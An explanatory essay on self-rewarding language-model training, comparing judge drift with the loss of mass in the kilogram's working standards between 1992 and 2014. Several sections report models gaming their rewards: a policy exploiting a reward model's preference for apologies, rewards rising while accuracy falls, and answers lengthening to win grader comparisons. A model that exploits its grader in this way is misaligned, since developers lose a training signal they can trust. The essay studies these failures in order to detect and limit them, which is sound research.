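# What keeps self-generated training standards from drifting when human references are removed

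## Standards, drift and what removing human references means

A self-generated training standard is a score, reward or grading rule that a language model produces and developers then use to train the same model or a copy of it. Developers began using these standards only a few years ago, because human ratings are slow and expensive and people cannot read everything a model writes during training. They now have to keep a standard from drifting when they can check it only against other standards produced the same way. Metrologists, who study measurement, have worked on this problem for well over a century.

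*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the simplest version of the practice step by step. Researchers give a model a batch of questions without answers. The model writes several candidate answers to each question, then scores them itself. Software pairs a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the first more probable and the second less probable. The changed model then writes and scores the next round of answers.

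Suppose a model gives four answers to a question about whether two cleaning products are safe to mix, and they score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Training will push the model towards whatever the 0.9 answer has and the 0.2 answer lacks. That may be correct chemistry, but it may also be length or a confident tone, and the training calculation can't distinguish between them. Everything that ties the scores to what people wanted predates the training loop: the human writing the model learned from, any human ratings used earlier in its training, the questions somebody chose, and the wording of the grading instruction. The questions and the instruction are outside the model and don't change, but what the model learned from human writing and ratings is stored in the same parameters that each round of training alters.

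### Policies, judges and rewards

The *policy* is the model being trained, in its role of producing answers. A *judge* is a model that scores or compares answers, and in the loop above the policy is also the judge. The *reward* is the number that training increases. *Ground truth* is the correct answer or intended verdict, which doesn't depend on the policy or the judge. A *reference* is anything used to check a standard, and an *anchor* is a reference that training cannot change, such as an answer key in a file, a stored human label or a physical constant.

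In reinforcement learning the policy produces answers, each answer earns a reward, and the update makes the answers that did better than average more likely. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write the quantity to maximise as

J(θ) = E[R(q, a)],

which is the average reward R over training questions q and the answers a that a policy with parameters θ gives to them. A widely used variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares answers to the same question: software subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight earn 1 and the other six earn 0, the two get a weight of about +1.73 in the update and the six about −0.58.

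Preference training needs only comparisons, in which a person or a judge picks the better of two answers. Developers then either fit a reward model to those picks and run reinforcement learning against it, or use a method such as direct preference optimisation, which updates the policy straight from the pairs.

The formula for J does not include ground truth. The software computes the update in the same way whether R comes from an answer key, paid raters or the policy's own scoring of its outputs. This makes *over-optimisation* possible. The reward is nearly always a stand-in for what the developers want. At first a higher reward tends to mean a better answer, but beyond some point the policy gains more reward from errors in the stand-in than from improving its answers.

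*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned during its training to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy found and repeatedly exploited this pattern, rewards swelled, and the run collapsed. Apologies are easy to notice, but *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty reward signals, includes a subtler case. In one run that used the policy's own majority answer as the answer key, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising, so monitoring the reward alone would not have revealed the problem.

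### What metrologists mean by a traceable result

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the field's dictionary, the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM). Its third edition, VIM3, defines a measurement result as having *metrological traceability* when a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the result's uncertainty. Traceability is a property of the result, not of an instrument or laboratory.

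JCGM defines calibration as a two-step process. The first step is to measure standards of known value with the instrument and record its readings, along with the uncertainties of both the standards and the readings. The second is to use the relation between them to convert later readings into results. If a shop scale shows 1,003 grams for a 1,000-gram weight, a later reading of 1,003 grams means 1,000 grams.

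The known weight needed calibration too, so standards form a hierarchy. At the top is a primary standard, which rests on a special measurement procedure or is an object that people have agreed on. JCGM's VIM3 entry *primary measurement standard* gives the international prototype of the kilogram, a metal cylinder, as an example of such an object. JCGM's VIM3 entry *reference measurement standard* defines a reference standard as the one that an organisation or a site designates for calibrating its other standards. Laboratories use working standards to calibrate and check instruments day to day, and usually calibrate the working standards against a reference standard. This reduces wear on the higher standards, but an error in a working standard passes to everything below it, as happened when an offset of 35 micrograms built up in the working standards for the kilogram. A rough counterpart in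 machine learning would put careful expert verdicts at the top, a reward model fitted to them in the middle, and a judge that takes little compute and scores millions of answers at the bottom.

Each link adds uncertainty, a measure of how widely the plausible values of the measured quantity spread, given what is known. If a 1-kilogram standard has an uncertainty of 3 micrograms and the comparison with it has an uncertainty of 4, the result has an uncertainty of 5, because independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Errors of 3 and 4 micrograms that always push in the same direction are not independent, and they add up to 7.

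Measurements can agree with each other and still be wrong. JCGM's VIM3 entry *measurement trueness* defines trueness as the closeness between the average of endlessly repeated measurements and a reference value, and notes that it is unrelated to random error. Ten thermometers from one faulty batch may agree to a hundredth of a degree but all read two degrees high, and averaging their readings does not remove that error. The same can happen when a model scores an answer ten times, or when ten copies of it vote. Yang and colleagues warn that rewards based on confidence or agreement can reinforce mistakes that the model's outputs share. How often this ruins a training run is an open question. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) calls the conditions under which label-free training works unsettled, and studies them by examining whether the error between two reward sources has a component shared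 across a batch. A shared component does not cancel in an update, whereas errors that point in many directions largely can.

Metrologists guard against shared error partly through design. Ehrlich and Rasberry (1998), in *Metrological Timelines in Traceability*, advise a laboratory to monitor its main standard with check standards built differently from it and from one another, so that they are less likely to drift together. By this criterion, a second copy of the same language model is a very poor check standard. In JCGM's vocabulary, comparing two standards counts as calibration only if the comparison is used to check and, if necessary, correct the value of one of them. If two judges score the same answers but their scores are not used in this way, neither judge gains a reference.

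A claim of traceability also refers to a standard at a particular time. Ehrlich and Rasberry describe a laboratory standard that gives one value for a stable object and later a higher one, while the check standards still give their old values. The laboratory standard has shifted by the difference. To claim that a later result is traceable to the standard as it used to be, the laboratory must subtract that shift or add it to the stated uncertainty. Without the check, the shift would have gone unnoticed and every later claim would have been wrong. The same requirement is severe for a training loop. A developer may find in January that a judge agrees with human raters on 90 per cent of answers, but after several hundred updates to the judge's parameters, that figure describes only the January version.

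JCGM notes that even an intact traceability chain does not guarantee that the uncertainty is adequate or that there are no mistakes. *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters, 2021) reproduces the policy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which likewise warns that traceability alone does not make a result fit for its purpose. The paper's guidance adds that using a calibrated instrument does not by itself make a result traceable. The provider has to document the measurement process and the whole chain.

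In English, "standard" can mean either a written specification or the thing one measures against. JCGM's VIM3 entry *measurement standard* notes both senses, but the vocabulary covers only the second. Self-judging models involve both. A grading instruction is a specification, and the judge that applies it behaves more like a working standard, so the scores can change even if the instruction's wording does not. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), a workshop in November 2025 concluded that metrology and AI need a shared terminology for AI.

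### What "removed" can mean

Yang and colleagues sort training methods into five levels by how much continuing human work each one needs. At L0, a person supplies an answer or verdict for every training item. At L1, those verdicts go into a reusable judge or reward model. At L2, rewards come from other sources, such as the model's confidence, agreement among its answers, existing references or the outcome of running a program. At L3, the tasks also come from the learning process. At L4, tasks, rewards and policy develop together while people set the intent, the safety constraints and independent oversight. The levels don't measure how reliable the result is. Every level depends on some human input, since even at L4 somebody chose the objectives and the starting data.

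So "removing human references" never means removing everything human, and writers use such phrases for at least three situations that call for different remedies.

Developers may stop collecting human labels. The policy keeps producing new answers, which people could rate but don't. Most self-rewarding methods fall into this category, though Yang and colleagues point out that many of them still start from a model with supervised training and use questions and judging formats that people wrote. Since developers could still buy labels, the practical question is how few are enough.

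Labels may instead stay in use but date from an early point in training. Ordinary training on human preferences already works like this between rounds of collection. Yang and colleagues write that reusing old feedback freezes both the scoring function and the range of examples behind it, and that coverage can become poor as the policy changes. How much that matters depends on what is being labelled. The answer to an arithmetic problem stays correct whichever model attempts it, but a rater's preference between two clumsy answers from last year's model is little help in judging two polished ones from this year's.

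The hardest case is when people can no longer judge the work. Long chains of reasoning are expensive to check, and on tasks near or beyond expert level, evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors. Spending more money does not restore the human reference. Sometimes a program can substitute for it, as when a person who cannot follow a proof runs a program that checks it formally, but no such program exists for a long strategic plan or a piece of legal advice.

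This last case is hard to study experimentally. Researchers need an outside grader to measure how far a self-generated standard drifts, so they keep a reference out of training and use it only for evaluation. Zhu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to grade answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and safety. Such results apply directly to cases where nobody collects labels or the labels are out of date. Extending them to tasks beyond human judgment is an inference, and a grader that is itself a language model may share some errors with the models it grades.

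### How a standard drifts

Drift is a change over time in what a standard rewards or measures, relative to what people meant it to measure. The most obvious cause is a change in the judge. When the policy and judge share parameters, every update to the policy's answers also changes the scoring, even if nobody intended it to.

Zhu and colleagues isolated this effect with a control and found that letting the judge change amplified the damage from bad initial scores. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on safety questions, and corrupted some of the scores it gave itself until only 72.1 per cent agreed with GPT-5. Two runs made the same first update on these scores. The judge then changed along with the policy in one run and stayed frozen in the other. By the third round, answer quality as GPT-5 graded it had dropped a further 12.8 points with the changing judge and 0.1 points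 with the frozen one. When the initial agreement was only 17.0 per cent, the further losses were 48.8 and 6.0 points.

A changing judge does not always get worse. Without any corruption, the same model's agreement rose from 84.8 to 91.1 per cent, and its answers improved from 89.9 to 92.2 per cent. Three rounds are also too few to show that freezing the judge is safe, because they give a policy little time to search a frozen judge for weaknesses.

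Given that time, a policy can find them, which is another kind of drift. The judge would still give any particular answer the same score, but the policy produces more of the answers that the judge gets wrong, as with the apologies. *Checking the Checkers* compares two scorers that rewarded the policy's confidence. The policy exploited the frozen scorer near step 100, while a scorer that kept updating with the policy held up for 150 steps, though this kind of reward also collapsed in longer runs elsewhere. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* also lets the reward model adapt to the policy during training, so that the policy has no fixed pattern to exploit. The frozen-judge control would suggest the opposite approach. The two findings are compatible if freezing the judge protects against errors that reinforce themselves, while updating it protects against errors that stay fixed.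 In that case neither approach solves the whole problem, and a developer has to know which kind of error is causing the harm.

The intended goal can also change while the judge and policy work correctly. A company that wanted thorough answers in January may want short ones by June, and the correct answer to a question about current law may change overnight. Machine-learning experiments mostly hold the goal constant, so the best treatment of this problem comes from metrology. Ehrlich and Rasberry list three things that may change during a measurement: the quantity being measured, the instrument and the reference standard. For a changing quantity, they tie each statement of uncertainty to a measurement event that is short compared with the time over which the quantity might change. The equivalent for human labels would be a date and a period of validity, which preference datasets could include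 with little extra effort.

Their list has no entry for a policy that finds the judge's errors, and the comparison between the two fields fails here. Training changes the policy in response to the judge's scores, whereas weighing a kilogram does not change its mass, so checks that suffice for a balance can miss problems in training. Rescoring a set of old answers will reveal that a judge has changed, but not that the policy has learned to exploit a fixed judge, because the old answers will get the same scores as before. Detecting that exploitation requires ground truth on the policy's newest answers, which a hidden answer key supplied in a 2026 audit of a self-judging model. Detecting a change in what people want requires asking them again, because neither check measures it.

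## Self-rewarding language models

In January 2024, Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University published *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which one model writes answers, scores them and trains on its own scores. Much of the later work on self-judging builds on this method. The researchers argued that human preference data may limit a model to the level of human judgment, and that a reward model that developers fit once and then freeze cannot improve while the policy does. So they deliberately let the judge change, hoping it would improve along with the policy.

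### The loop of January 2024

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" starts with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The paper fine-tunes it on two small sets from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. One set contains 3,200 instructions, each with a top-ranked human answer.

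The other set, of 1,630 examples, taught the model to judge. Open Assistant has human rankings of answers but no written justifications or scores, so the researchers had a model write those and kept only the ones whose scores matched the human rankings. They also discarded some examples that scored 4 out of 5, because that score was far too common.

They called the resulting model M1. Each later model came from one pass through a loop:

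1. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new instructions. It works from eight examples, six of them from the human seed set.
2. The current model writes four answers to each instruction.
3. The same model scores every answer out of 5, three times over, and software averages the scores.
4. Software pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drops the pair if they tie.
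5. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on these pairs, and the new model goes back to step 2.

The first pass gave 3,964 pairs and a model called M2. The second gave 6,942 pairs and M3.

Under the scoring instruction in step 3, an answer can earn up to five points, one each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being clear and well organised, and showing expertise without padding. When the researchers instead tried an instruction that described the five scores as a multiple-choice list of quality grades, the share of answer pairs that an early model ranked in the same order as humans did fell from 65.1 to 26.6 per cent.

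| Model | Training | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length | Pairs in the human order | Whole rankings matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Seed answers | not given | not given | 65.1% | 10.1% |
| M1 | Seed answers and seed judgements | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% | 13.1% |
| M2 | M1 plus one self-scored round | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% | 14.3% |
| M3 | M2 plus another self-scored round | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% | 14.3% |

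The win rates, which doubled in two rounds, come from AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those from GPT-4 Turbo. In direct comparisons on other instructions, M3 beat M2 47.7 per cent of the time, lost 12.5 per cent and tied the rest.

The evidence that the judge improved is weaker. Its agreement with held-out human rankings rose by 16.6 points, but 13.6 came from training on the seed judgements, before any self-scoring, and only 3 from the two self-scored rounds. The held-out set has about 190 instructions, or roughly 500 pairs, so one standard error is nearly 2 points. The share of instructions for which the judge matched the whole human ranking rose from 13.1 to 14.3 per cent, a difference of about two instructions. Most of the measures improved, so the effect may well be real, but it is small.

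### The human references that stayed

The loop uses no human labels, but the experiment still relied heavily on human input. The policy learned what a good reply looks like from the seed answers, and Llama 2-Chat continued to use the seed instructions as examples when it wrote new ones. Most of the judge's measured gain in agreement with people came from the seed judgements. People also wrote the scoring instruction used in every round, and selected it by testing it against human rankings.

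Two other references are easier to miss. Llama 2-Chat had already been trained on more than a million human annotations. And to decide when to stop preference training, the researchers saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2, an Anthropic model, compare its answers with those of the previous copy. This gave an outside judge some power to end a round that was starting to do harm.

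Yuan and colleagues describe the seed judgements as helpful but not strictly necessary. Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERL*, reran the method without either seed set on Qwen3-8B, a newer Alibaba model that was already a capable assistant. They report that its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which corrects for model graders' tendency to prefer longer answers, fell from 52.4 to 51.3 per cent. This isn't a clean test of the seed data, since the starting model was also different and the researchers were using the old method as a baseline for their own. Their own method, also without seed data, reached 59.9 per cent, partly by rewarding individual verdicts that fit the overall ranking, a kind of majority vote.

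The seed judgements may help by giving the model a good enough starting point. Zhu and colleagues ran the 2024 loop on safety questions with several small models. Over three rounds, Qwen-2.5-7B improved from 86.6 to 90.1 per cent in answer quality, as graded by GPT-5, while Llama-3.2-3B fell from 88.6 to 45.4 per cent, although nobody had tampered with its scores. The two models began with answers of similar quality, but Llama's scores agreed with GPT-5's only 71.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers corrected enough of its wrong scores, Llama improved for a round or two and then levelled off.

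For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the break-even point was an initial agreement of around 80 per cent. The researchers stress that this point depends on the model and the task, so developers should not apply the figure to other settings. They can, however, estimate a judge's agreement from a small number of outside labels. In a trial with 32 labels, the estimates were typically off by 3 or 4 points, which was accurate enough to distinguish a healthy run at 91.1 per cent from a damaged one at 74.4 per cent.

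### Judging the judgements

The 2024 loop trains the model only on pairs of answers, so any improvement in its scoring is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by a team at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, adds pairs of judgements. For each instruction, the model scores each of its seven answers 11 times. Software picks the answer whose scores vary most, and the model compares its judgements of that answer two at a time, choosing the one that applies the scoring instruction more accurately. The strongest and weakest judgements then form a training pair.

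The team also had to stop answers from growing longer every round. Software chose the shortest answer with nearly the top score as the winner and the longest answer with nearly the bottom score as the loser.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent over four rounds of training. The 2024 loop with the same length control reached 35.5 per cent, so judging the judgements added about 4 points.

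Meanwhile, the judge drifted. When the model compared two of its judgements in the first round, it preferred the one with the higher score 63 per cent of the time. In the second round this rose to 97.7 per cent, so the quality of the reasoning had almost no influence on the choice. The judge also became more lenient, as its average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 although the answers still came from the original model.

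A uniform rise in scores does not directly harm preference training, because only the difference between two answers to the same instruction counts. But scores crowded near the maximum leave less room to tell answers apart, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* lists this among the method's limitations. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last into the later rounds. The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and it attributes the lack of further progress in the third to a growing preference for whichever judgement came first.

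### Making two internal rewards agree

A model that has gone through direct preference optimisation contains two rewards. One is the verdict it writes when somebody asks it to judge. The other is implicit in its probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

plus a term that is the same for every answer to question x. Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives to answer y, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a reference model gives to it, usually the model before training, and β is a constant. An answer that training has made more probable has a positive implicit reward.

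If self-rewarding works as intended, the two rewards should favour the same response in each pair. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B with the 2024 method and found that the two rewards disagreed on about half of all pairs, as would be expected by chance. More training didn't reduce the disagreement, which on new pairs went from 49.5 per cent in the first round to 52.5 per cent in the third.

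The same researchers showed that raw win rates can mislead. The 2024 method raised the raw win rate of the stronger Mistral-7B-Instruct from 16.1 to 28.4 per cent over three rounds, but nearly all of that apparent gain came from longer answers. Answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 23.5 to 26.7 per cent in the first round and then fell back to 24.0.

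Their fix penalises disagreement between the two rewards and trains the policy only on pairs where they agree. With it, the length-controlled rate rose from 22.1 to 35.0 per cent for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 10.8 to 24.9 per cent for the weaker Mistral-7B. Training Mistral-7B on scores from a separate reward model, fitted to outside preference data, reached only 15.9 per cent.

Two rewards in the same parameters could easily agree on a wrong answer, so Zhou and colleagues checked them on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known labels. Where the two rewards agreed, their verdicts were more accurate than those of either reward alone, which makes agreement a useful filter in this setting. But it accounts for only part of the improvement. When they left the penalty out of the third round for Mistral-7B, the win rate still rose from 18.5 to 22.7 per cent, compared with 24.9 per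 cent when they included it.

### Keeping good and bad answers apart

The loop can also stall. As a model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best, so it learns less and less from comparing them. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score both answers in the training pairs for Llama-3.1-8B, and the gap between the scores shrank ninefold over the run.

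The mathematics of preference training explains why this matters. Each update is proportional to

∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x),

which is the direction that makes the winning answer y_w more probable, minus the direction that does the same for the losing answer y_l. If the model represents the two answers almost identically, the terms nearly cancel and the model barely changes. The little signal that remains is probably less trustworthy too, since the judge has to separate two answers of almost the same quality.

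The repair uses answers from other versions of the model. If the initial model's worst answer scores lower than the current model's worst, it becomes the losing answer in the training pair. The researchers then train a temporary model on those pairs, and its best answer becomes the winner if it scores higher than the current model's best. Two rounds of this use about as much computing power as four ordinary ones. After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B had a length-controlled win rate of 27.9 per cent, against 19.9 for the 2024 method. Most of the gain came from using the initial model's answers, since that change alone gave a win rate of 25.7 per cent over four rounds.

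Training cannot change the initial model, so it serves as a limited anchor inside the loop. It provides a fixed example of what to move away from but doesn't define what is good, and the current model still does all the scoring. When Wang and colleagues used a stronger, separate judge with 13 billion parameters instead, both their method and the 2024 one did better. A separate judge with 6 billion parameters did about as well as self-judging.

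None of these repairs stops the judge from changing during training. Zhu and colleagues tried a compromise between freezing the judge and letting it change freely. They took 16 fixed pairs of questions and answers, worked out which parameter changes would alter the model's verdicts on them, and halved that part of every update. Llama-3.2-3B then finished at 84.4 per cent, compared with 45.4 per cent without the change, but still below its starting score. The three stronger models scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower than they did with ordinary training.

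### Whether models favour their own answers

A common objection to self-rewarding is that language models are biased judges of their own work. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) traces this objection to Panickssery and colleagues, who reported that models could recognise their own output and tended to choose it, and to Liu and colleagues, who wrote of "narcissistic evaluation". It also points out that checking whether a model prefers its own answers is a weak test of bias, because a strong model may be right to prefer its answers to a weak model's.

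In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) question the evidence that LLM judges are biased toward their own answers. Early tests had no ground truth, so they could not distinguish bias from correct recognition of a better answer. Later researchers fixed this by counting only the cases in which the judge voted for its own answer even though it was worse. But the judge tends to find those questions hard, and a judge that is guessing will often vote for itself by chance.

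The control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If a judge votes for its own bad answer 40 per cent of the time and for the other model's bad answer 35 per cent of the time, only the 5-point difference can be self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual findings remained statistically significant. On news summaries, GPT-4 was more likely to vote for another model's inferior summary than for its own.

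Some of the bias remains. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the excess grew with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds some bias after matching outputs by how predictable they are to the judge, clearly on programming tasks but only marginally on health questions. This remaining bias was stronger for outputs that the judge recognised as its own.

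A judge's bias toward its own writing probably matters less for a self-rewarding loop than the debate suggests, because in the 2024 version every candidate answer comes from the same model. If the judge adds half a point to anything it wrote, both answers in a pair get the half point and their ranking stays the same. The bias could still affect the ranking if the judge favoured the answers most typical of itself, or if the loop compared current answers with older ones, as Wang and colleagues' method does.

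The innocent explanation for a judge's errors is that they come mostly from guessing on questions the model cannot answer. This is the more worrying explanation here, because the judge's scores would then be least informative on the questions where the policy has most to learn. That fits the 2024 results, where the gains were smallest in mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues took this as a sign that their training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

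### Few rounds, and other models as graders

In the 2024 experiment, the model learned from its own scores only twice, because the first of the three iterations often cited was ordinary training on human data. Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* covers four. Zhu and colleagues extended some runs to six, but only after manipulating the training questions, and those runs were still declining at the end. With so few rounds, nobody can tell a loop that settles at a higher level from one that improves for a while and then goes wrong. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off and left open whether the policy would learn to exploit its own judge.

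Theory does not yet fill the gap. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers guarantees for iterative self-rewarding, but its reward is the log-probability the current model assigns to an answer, so a mistake scores well if the model assigns it a high probability.

The win rates above are also limited as evidence because nearly all of them come from GPT-4 or a close relative. A policy that learned to please language-model judges in general would score well with both its own judge and GPT-4. The answers from Yuan's models more than doubled in length between M1 and M3, and the published win rates are not corrected for that. On tests with answer keys, M3 did somewhat worse than M1, falling from 57.5 to 53.1 per cent on a set of hard science questions and from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent on school mathematics. Human judges also preferred the later models, but they were the researchers themselves, who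 compared answers to only 50 instructions without knowing which model had written which answer.

The human rankings used to test the judge are of answers written by people. Like any fixed set, they can't show whether the policy has found answers that the judge overrates. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* had no human rankings of model-written answers and used GPT-4 as the reference for those.

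## The kilogram's working standards, 1992 to 2014

Researchers who ran self-rewarding loops could compare a changing judge with GPT-4 or with stored human rankings. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which maintained the world's unit of mass, could compare its everyday standards only with one another from 1992 until 2014. When its staff finally compared them with the object that defined the kilogram, all of them had lost mass, and the unit that BIPM passed on to national laboratories was off by 35 micrograms (µg), or 35 parts in a billion. In 2013 BIPM had put the uncertainty at 7 µg.

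### How BIPM kept the unit

Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of the international prototype, a platinum-iridium cylinder that BIPM keeps near Paris. Handling can wear the metal, so staff kept the prototype in a safe with its six official copies and took it out only for rare measurement campaigns, one of which ended in 1992.

During that campaign BIPM calibrated a set of working standards, cylinders of the same alloy, against the prototype. Later changes brought the set to ten, eight for routine weighing and two for special use. Together they represented what BIPM called its *as-maintained mass unit*, its best available estimate of the prototype's mass. To find the mass of its own prototype, a national laboratory sent the cylinder to BIPM, where staff weighed it against working standards and issued a certificate.

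Working standards also change, because dirt from the air makes them heavier and use can make them lighter. BIPM's staff therefore compared them with each other from time to time, decided which had been most stable, and used those to recalibrate the ones that had moved furthest from the group's mean. To decide which had been most stable, they adopted whichever assumption gave the set the best overall stability since the previous comparison. Michael Stock of BIPM explained this method at a meeting of the Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM), the expert committee that deals with the kilogram, and CCM's *Report of the 15th meeting* (2015) describes it.

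This rule is biased towards finding too little change. Suppose standard A has become 40 µg heavier relative to standard B since the last comparison. A may have gained 40 µg, B may have lost 40, or A may have lost 20 and B 60. The balance gives the same reading in all three cases. Anyone following the rule will prefer the most stable explanation, so they will choose one of the first two, with 40 µg of total change, over the third, with 80. But if both standards are wearing away, the third is correct.

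BIPM's 1992 calibration of its working standards had an uncertainty of 2.3 µg. By 2013, staff had raised this to 7 µg to allow for mass changes they knew little about. They chose the size of this allowance by judgement because they had no measurement to base it on.

### The 2014 recalibration

Metrologists were preparing to replace the prototype, so BIPM took it out again for a campaign named the Extraordinary Calibrations. They planned to define the kilogram through the Planck constant, a fixed quantity in quantum physics, and first had to measure that constant in terms of the existing kilogram. CCM wanted at least one measurement with an uncertainty of no more than 2 parts in 100 million, or 20 µg in a kilogram. It also wanted the mass standards in those experiments linked as directly as possible to the prototype.

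Staff cleaned the prototype and its copies with solvent and steam. The kilogram's definition referred to the prototype's mass just after this cleaning, since a dirty cylinder weighs more. Two washes removed 17 µg from the prototype and an average of 15 µg per cylinder across all seven. Staff then compared the clean cylinders with the working standards.

| Cylinders | Use between 1992 and 2014 | Change relative to the prototype |
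|---|---|---|
| Six official copies | None, in the prototype's safe | −1 µg on average (−6 to +3) |
| No. 34, French Academy of Sciences | None, in storage in Paris | −1 µg |
| No. 25, special-use working standard | Occasional | −18 µg |
| No. 73, special-use working standard | Occasional | −33 µg |
| All ten working standards | Occasional to heavy | −18 to −88 µg |

Stock (2015), in *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition*, gave the offset of the as-maintained unit as +35 µg. The offset is positive because the working standards had become lighter, so anything weighed against them was assigned too high a value. For example, if a working standard had a mass of exactly 1 kg in 1992 and has since lost 35 µg unnoticed, a national prototype that balances it today also has a mass of 1 kg minus 35 µg, but its certificate will give 1 kg.

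At the CCM meeting, Carl Williams of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called the mismatch between the 35 µg error and the 7 µg uncertainty the biggest issue, and Stock agreed. An error five times the standard uncertainty is practically impossible if the uncertainty has been estimated correctly.

### Why internal comparison could not show the loss

A mass comparator, the type of balance that laboratories use for this work, measures the difference between two nearly equal masses. If m_i is the mass of standard i, then weighing it against standard j gives

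d_ij = m_i − m_j.

Each weighing gives only the difference between two masses, so adding the same amount to every mass would leave all the readings unchanged. Ten standards allow 45 pairings, but only nine of the differences are independent. The other 36 help only to average out random error and expose mistakes. Nine independent equations cannot determine ten masses, so an outside condition is needed. In 2014 BIPM's staff had 840 equations from weighings, and added the condition that the freshly washed prototype was exactly 1 kg. In the years before, the added condition was their assumption about which working standards had stayed the same.

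The consequence for drift follows in two lines. Let δ_i be the true change in standard i since the last comparison. A laboratory may rely on one standard, on a few or on all of them, in proportions w_j that add up to 1. In each case it is assuming that the weighted average change of those standards is zero, and the change it infers for standard i is

δ_i − Σ w_j δ_j.

Now split each true change into a part s that all the standards share and an individual part e_i. The inferred change becomes

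(s + e_i) − (s + Σ w_j e_j) = e_i − Σ w_j e_j.

The shared part has cancelled whatever weights the laboratory assigns to its standards, so s is the same whether the laboratory relies on its steadiest standard, averages all ten or discards the outliers. A more precise balance doesn't help either.

Suppose that ten standards lose 35 µg each, give or take individual changes with a standard deviation of 5 µg. The staff can see only the individual changes. By the usual formula, the uncertainty of the mean is 5/√10, or about 1.6 µg, so the mean looks good to 1.6 µg when it is in fact 35 µg off. With a hundred standards it would look good to 0.5 µg and would still be 35 µg off. The full expression is

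u² = σ²/n + τ²,

where σ is the scatter, n the number of standards and τ the uncertainty about a change common to all of them. More standards reduce the first term only, and the weighings give no information about τ. BIPM's figure of 7 µg was partly an attempt to guess it.

The actual losses varied more than in this example. Stock noted that BIPM had seen the standards drift relative to one another but had missed the drift they shared. Even the least worn standard had lost 18 µg, so relying on it throughout would still have left an error of roughly that size.

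The same algebra applies to copies of a language-model judge, whose scores for an answer x all contain a shared error b(x). Comparing the copies cancels b(x) and leaves only their individual errors. If b(x) is the same for every answer, it does little direct harm in preference training, as with the increasingly lenient judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. The kilogram's offset was similar: it was the same for every 1 kg standard on a given date, so BIPM could subtract it once it knew the size. A shared tendency to overrate long answers is worse because it raises some scores more than others, which can change which answer wins, and subtracting a constant does not remove it.

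### Agreement around the world

National laboratories compared their kilograms during the same period and found good agreement. In *Key comparison of 1 kg stainless steel mass standards*, Becerra, Borys and colleagues (2014) reported a comparison that began in October 2011. BIPM sent pairs of steel cylinders to 16 laboratories, which measured them without knowing each other's results. The results from 14 laboratories were consistent with each other. Becerra, Borys and colleagues took this as evidence of "good uniformity" in mass measurement worldwide since 1992.

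The laboratories agreed, but they had all obtained their kilogram from BIPM, so they shared its error to a degree that depended on when they had last sent in their prototypes. In hindsight, the results may show this dependence. Laboratories last calibrated by BIPM before 2008 gave values 15.7 µg below BIPM's on average, while those with later calibrations were only 2.9 µg below. This would be expected if BIPM's unit had been drifting upwards and the older calibrations reflected less of the drift. The evidence is thin, since the 12.8 µg gap is less than twice its uncertainty if the two averages are independent.

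Becerra and colleagues instead recommended studying how mass standards age and having BIPM calibrate the national prototypes more often. This is sensible advice in general, but at the time, more frequent calibration would have brought the laboratories' values closer to BIPM's and further from the international prototype's.

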